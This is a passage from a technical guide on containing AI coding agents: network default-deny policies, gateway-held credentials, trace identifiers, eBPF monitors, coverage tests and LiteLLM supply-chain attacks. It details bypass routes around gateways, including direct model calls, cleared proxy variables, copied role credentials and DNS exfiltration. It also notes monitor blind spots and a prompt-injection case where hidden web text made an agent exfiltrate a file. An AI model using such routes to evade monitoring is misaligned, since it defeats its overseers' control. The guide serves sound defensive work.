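Five of the session's twelve actions reached the forward proxy only because each program followed a setting. To enforce that route, an organisation has to make other routes fail. It can block direct connections with network rules around the agent, or set up the destination service to accept only calls from the gateway.

### A default-deny network policy

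Podala Narasimha's example policy is for Cilium, networking software for Kubernetes. It applies to pods (small groups of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit) labelled `agent`. Once a policy with outbound rules selects a pod, Cilium drops every outgoing connection that no rule permits. Cilium enforces the rules outside the pod, so a program inside can't escape them by clearing an environment variable. The example permits only DNS lookups and connections to the agent gateway and one host of Amazon's Bedrock model service.

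Network packets contain IP addresses, not host names, so Cilium reads the answers to the pod's DNS lookups and permits the addresses that belong to the named host. If a shell command in this pod calls a third party's API, the lookup succeeds but the connection fails. A push over SSH also fails.

However, the Bedrock exception lets model calls bypass the gateway. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent also has its own cloud role that can invoke the model, so a script in the pod can call Bedrock directly. An LLM gateway's budgets, prompt screening and checks on proposed tool calls wouldn't apply to that call.

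Closing this path takes a few changes to the policy:

| Destination | Published policy | With the model path closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster DNS | Any name | Only the gateway's name |
| Agent gateway | Allowed | Allowed, for model calls as well as tool calls |
| Bedrock host | Allowed | Blocked for the agent, allowed for the gateway |
| Anything else | Blocked | Blocked |

The administrator also has to point the harness at the gateway and move the cloud role from the agent's account to the gateway's. If the agent keeps the role, someone who copies the role's temporary credentials out of the pod can use them from another network until they expire. The narrower DNS rule is possible because the agent no longer needs to look up outside hosts, and the rule also stops data from leaving through DNS lookups.

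The printed policy covers only pods with the right label. Podala Narasimha's text says the agents' namespace should start from default-deny, which needs a separate rule for all pods there. Without that rule, a pod with a missing or misspelled label has unrestricted network access. The platform team also needs to own the link between each agent's account and its cloud role. Otherwise, an agent that can edit objects in its own namespace might widen its cloud permissions.

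The three large cloud providers differ in how well they support filtering by host name. Amazon's built-in network policies can't do it, so customers have to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. Microsoft sells it as an add-on and warns of possible slowdowns above about 1,000 requests a second per pod. Google includes it in one of its networking options but limits each host name to 50 addresses.

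Default-deny also breaks ordinary tools, such as one that fetches documentation from the web. Podala Narasimha suggests sending this traffic through an inspecting proxy and requiring human approval when a code sandbox needs the internet. In practice, someone has to keep adding exceptions, and each one reopens part of the network.

### Keeping the real credentials at the gateway

Network rules work only on networks that the organisation controls, and a developer's laptop at home may have a direct route to every service. Credential custody covers that case. If only the gateway holds a valid key to a service, an agent that bypasses the gateway can still connect to the service, but the service rejects its call.

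The company Tuskira has released an open-source gateway that does this for both MCP tools and model calls. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* describes the usual alternative, in which teams copy model keys and tool credentials into each agent's configuration on every laptop and build machine. Anyone who gets one of those files gets the credentials in it.

With Tuskira's gateway, the agent holds only a gateway key. Suppose it wants to open an issue on GitHub:

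1. The agent sends the tool call to the gateway with its key and the name of a profile, which determines the tools it may use.
2. The gateway checks the key and whether the profile permits that tool.
3. If it doesn't, the gateway returns an error and logs the attempt, and GitHub receives nothing.
4. If it does, the gateway takes the GitHub token from an encrypted store, attaches it and forwards the call.

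A developer sends model calls through the same gateway by changing the base address in the model provider's software library. The gateway then records the tokens and an estimated cost for each call.

Help Net Security's reviewer flags two defaults that operators should change. A gateway key has no fixed profile unless an administrator binds it to one, and whoever uses an unbound key chooses a profile in a request header. Someone who steals an unbound key can therefore request the most powerful profile, while a key bound to Tuskira's sample profile for build machines gives access to only one tool. PayPal's gateway is designed to avoid this problem. Platforms can add labels to a user's token, such as a workflow name, but the labels only sort usage records and never widen access.

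The other default is in the demonstration setup, which stores model request and response bodies, up to 1 MiB each, so that an administrator can view them in a console. One setting turns this storage off. The bodies contain whatever prompts and code the agents send, and can also contain credentials. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM, the maker of another open-source gateway, has seen cases of Claude Code putting a user's GitHub token into a response body. A gateway that logs response bodies would then store a working token, which defeats part of the purpose of custody.

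The demonstration setup also lets the gateway connect to its host machine and to local addresses for testing. Tuskira tells operators to remove both exceptions on any shared installation.

Custody has no effect on services that need no credential, such as public websites and most package registries. It also doesn't help if a copy of the old key remains in a settings file, so the organisation has to revoke the keys it handed out and issue new ones to the gateway alone. Using custody with a default-deny network covers more than perfecting either one, because the network blocks a script that gets past custody with a developer's personal key (action 2), and custody keeps the company's keys from the laptop at home, which the company's network rules don't reach.

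Together they also make it easier to stop an agent. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed procedure that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pods, cuts off their network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. If every route out depends on that identity, revoking it is enough to cut the agent off, even if its process keeps running.

### Joining the records with a trace identifier

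An organisation with four control points has at least four logs. To connect them, the first program that handles a task creates a random trace identifier, and each later program copies it into its own requests and log entries. Each step, called a span, also has its own identifier and records which span caused it, so the entries form a tree.

Podala Narasimha describes a trace that starts with an alert about errors in a checkout service. One agent reads the service's logs through the gateway and summarises them. Another proposes a restart, which the gateway holds until an engineer approves it. A tool server then performs the restart, and the Kubernetes API server records it. An investigator who finds the restart in the API server's log can follow the identifier back to the approval and the original alert.

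The agent's side supplies the identifier, so a faulty or misdirected agent could omit it or reuse one from another task. PayPal's gateway ignores clients' request identifiers and generates its own, because its usage database uses them to remove duplicates and a client could otherwise corrupt the count. A gateway can also log the caller's trace identifier in a separate field, treated as unverified, so that operators can match its records with those from other systems. The caller's credential is still the evidence of who made the request.

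Traces also end wherever a program doesn't pass the identifier on. A `curl` command in the agent's shell won't add one by itself, and SSH and DNS have no standard place for it. Podala Narasimha also notes that standards don't yet define how to record an agent's reasoning in a trace or how to carry a user's identity through a chain of agents.

### Monitoring on the agent's machine

Software on the machine can record actions that carry no identifier and actions that produce no traffic. On Linux, much of this software uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared ways of recording a machine's activity, and eBPF was the only one that fully met its criteria for efficiency, visibility and safety. eBPF's reliability across kernel versions depended on which kernel interfaces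 the monitoring program used. This may be why ActPlane, which also relies on the kernel, loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, use eBPF to connect what a model proposed with what the machine did. Their monitor reads the model traffic inside the agent's process, where the encryption library handles it in readable form, so it needs no proxy. It also records the processes that start, the files they open and the connections they make. To match the two, it uses three clues:

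- whether the agent's process, or one of its descendants, performed the action
- whether the action came shortly after a model response, within 100 to 500 milliseconds
- whether a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the action

A separate language model then reviews the combined record for suspicious behaviour. In one test, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The monitor merged 521 events into 37, and the reviewing model rated the sequence as a likely attack. The review happened after the attack, so the system raises alarms but doesn't block anything. The paper gives no rate of false alarms or missed attacks.

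With the monitor running, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to study a code repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project, an average increase of 2.9%. The researchers ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without. The code-writing task took about 23 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by the one second the monitor appeared to add.

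If an agent edits a backup script in the afternoon and a scheduler runs it at night, neither a trace identifier nor a 500-millisecond window would connect the agent with that run. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks such delayed effects by marking processes and files in the kernel. Every process that the agent starts inherits a mark. When a marked process writes to a file, the file receives the mark, and so does any process that later reads the file. In a controlled test, the system reconstructed a chain between processes that was missing from the agent's own trace. Across the tests, it added 0.2% to 3.5% to running time.

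A mark shows only possible influence. The system also marks a parent process when a marked child ends, even if the child passed nothing back. On a busy machine, one widely read file could spread the mark to many unrelated programs, so investigators would have to separate real effects from accidental links. The marks are in kernel memory, so they presumably wouldn't survive a restart between the edit and the nightly run. The system tracks processes and ordinary files but not network connections, so an organisation would still need the gateways' logs.

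Some tools on the machine can also block actions. Podala Narasimha's example uses Tetragon, an open-source program, to kill any process in a code sandbox that tries to open the folder where Kubernetes stores account tokens. The sandbox has no token, so no legitimate program should need to open that folder, and the rule is unlikely to interrupt real work. Rules about files that agents do need are much harder to write.

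All of this requires a machine the organisation controls, and the eBPF tools work mainly on Linux. A monitor that reads model traffic before encryption is another place where prompts and keys exist in readable form.

### Testing the coverage

An organisation can check whether traffic follows the routes shown in its diagram of the control points by sending a harmless request for each class of action and seeing where it goes. Each request contains a marker, such as a random string, that is easy to find in a log. The organisation also needs a test website, a test SSH server and a test domain whose name server it runs.

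| Action | Harmless test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Model call through the gateway (1) | Send a prompt that contains the marker | The LLM gateway logs it |
| Direct model call (2) | Call a provider with a test key | The connection fails, and the provider records no use of the key |
| Remote tool call (3) | Ask to scale a disposable service to zero | The tool gateway refuses and logs the call |
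| Company API (6) | Send the same change straight to the API | The API refuses and logs it |
| Local file edit (4) | Create a file with the marker in its name | The monitor on the machine records it |
| Web requests (5, 7, 8, 12) | Request the unlisted test site from the local MCP server, the shell, the package manager and the browser | Every attempt fails, and the site receives nothing |
| SSH (9) | Connect to the test server | The connection fails |
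| Name lookup (10) | Look up a name that contains the marker in the test domain | The company's resolver refuses, and the domain's name server receives nothing |
| Provider's web search (11) | Send a model request with the search enabled | The LLM gateway refuses it |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run each test inside the agent's own environment, with the agent's account and tools. A test from an administrator's terminal may follow different rules.
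2. Look for the marker in the log of the control point that should have handled the request, and also at the destination. A log entry that reads "blocked" is weak evidence if the test site received the request anyway.
3. Repeat the web requests with the proxy variables cleared. Any request that now succeeds depended on cooperation.
4. Send one permitted request of each kind, to confirm that the controls haven't also stopped legitimate work.

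If a request succeeded without being logged, the organisation has found a coverage gap. A request that failed without being logged is a smaller problem, but nobody would notice an agent trying it repeatedly.

The organisation should repeat the tests after every configuration change, including software updates. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* describes how a routine update to the company's gateway software stopped it from charging customers for six and a half days in June 2026. The agents worked normally throughout. FutureSearch had many alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that dropped to zero, and an engineer noticed the problem by accident. A control point's log can stop receiving entries in the same way, so an alert for an unexpected lack of entries is as useful as one for unusual activity.

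PayPal found a similar fault before it did damage. Its proxy discards certain data from the control service without warning unless the configuration lists that data as permitted. Every usage-record field that depended on the data would have been empty. Sasidharan and colleagues write that only an end-to-end test with a real copy of the proxy caught the mistake.

Permissions need testing too. The security company Check Point found in 2026 that LiteLLM users with few privileges could reach administrative functions. It advises organisations to test that limited accounts can't exceed their permissions, as TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports. The tests should also cover rules introduced in shadow mode, where the gateway logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. If somebody forgets to switch such a rule to enforcement, it looks active in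 the log but blocks nothing. PayPal introduces new spending rules in shadow mode to avoid stopping work by mistake.

### What happens when a control point fails

PayPal's engineers asked of each component in the gateway what should happen to a request if that component breaks. Their answers differ according to the component's job:

| Failure | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The control service is unavailable | Refuses the request |
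| The access policy returns an error | Refuses the request |
| The spending policy returns an error | Refuses the request, or only logs the error in shadow mode |
| A data-protection check can't finish | Doesn't send the request |
| The configuration is invalid at start-up | Doesn't start |
| A policy update fails to load | Keeps the last working version |
| The metrics service is unavailable | Handles requests as usual |
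| The client disconnects during a response | Still writes the usage record |

Access control and data protection fail closed. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a rule doesn't count as one if it silently stops working during an outage. If the data-loss check failed open, an outage would send customer records to a provider while engineers were busy with something else, and an attacker could disable the check by overloading it. The metrics service fails open because the company didn't want a broken dashboard to stop thousands of people from working.

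The choice for metrics is safe mainly because PayPal keeps its permanent usage record in the proxy's own log. The proxy writes to that log every few seconds, even for unfinished requests, so a crash loses only the latest entries. An organisation whose only log comes from a service that fails open would let its agents keep working during an outage with no record of what they did. It might reasonably refuse risky tool calls until logging works again, while still allowing reads.

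The drawback of keeping the last working policy is that if an administrator withdraws someone's access and the update fails to load, the old permission remains in force. PayPal's management system therefore displays the saved and enforced versions separately. For an urgent withdrawal, the administrator has to check that the enforced version has changed.

A gateway that fails closed stops every agent behind it when it breaks. PayPal measures its gateway's availability at 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, but it runs the gateway in several regions and has a team of engineers for it. A gateway can also refuse legitimate work while it is running. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a fault in February in which LiteLLM's gateway reloaded its list of models but didn't update a related list. For about three hours, it refused a new Anthropic model to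 users who had permission for all of Anthropic's models.

When a gateway breaks, people under pressure will look for a way around it. A developer who pastes a provider key into a script during an outage may leave it there afterwards. A company can prepare with a second gateway that enforces the same rules, or with an emergency route that only a few people can open and that closes automatically. Its coverage tests should include the emergency route.

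Delay is a smaller drawback. It was a few milliseconds in PayPal's benchmark, and human approval of a risky call takes far longer than any of the software.

### Compromises of gateway software

A gateway that holds everyone's credentials and reads everyone's prompts is an attractive target. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own system and say its security has to match the most sensitive application it serves. Within eight months in 2026, attackers twice compromised releases of LiteLLM, one of the most widely used LLM gateways, and exploited two flaws in its code.

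On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, which stayed online for about 40 minutes and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. LiteLLM suspects the attack came through a compromised security scanner in its build process (*Security Update*, 2026). In August, researchers linked an archive of data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image pinned its components to specific versions and didn't pick up the malicious ones.

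The next attacks targeted running gateways. NVD's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in how the LiteLLM gateway checked keys, which let people without an account read its database and the credentials it manages. Attempts to exploit the flaw began about 36 hours after its disclosure, according to ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

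In June, CISA confirmed attacks exploiting another flaw, in a feature for testing MCP servers before saving them. The flaw let any user with a valid key run commands on the gateway's machine, and researchers found that a fault in a separate web component could remove the need for a key. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that an attacker could then take the stored provider keys and move on to connected systems. No details of the attacks were public.

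The October attack traces back to May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an experimental agent platform. The team marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which summarises LiteLLM's own analysis, an attacker used the key to enter the platform on 10 October and found a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of the whole organisation. The attacker used that access to obtain two engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had relaxed its release rules that same week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker triggered a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

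The malicious package was available from Python's public registry for under two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. The infected container images stayed up for just over two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security. The malware collected credentials whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

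LiteLLM has said that its own pipeline built, signed and published the release, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Pinning a specific version would again have protected customers, because the attacker also replaced the container images under general labels such as `latest`, and customers who followed those labels received the bad build. But a customer who never updates keeps the flaws that attackers exploited earlier in the year. A workable compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine releases and to install security fixes as soon as possible. Attacks started 36 hours after disclosure, so a monthly update schedule is too slow for this kind of software.

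The measures that contain an agent also help contain a compromised gateway. In both release attacks, the malicious code sent its data to a domain that included LiteLLM's name but that no gateway needs to contact. A default-deny policy that let the gateway reach only its model providers and tool servers would have blocked uploads from the gateway, but not from laptops and build machines that had installed the package. The policy has to list exact host names, because an administrator could easily mistake such a domain for a legitimate one.

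Organisations can also reduce what there is to steal. PayPal's gateway uses its own machine identity for models in the cloud and short-lived credentials for applications. An attacker who controls such a gateway can still make calls during the intrusion, but has fewer permanent keys to steal. Copying keys to every laptop spreads the risk over many small thefts that are each hard to notice, while a gateway concentrates it in one system that a team can watch. The gateway is safer only if a team does watch it and can replace every key it holds at short notice.
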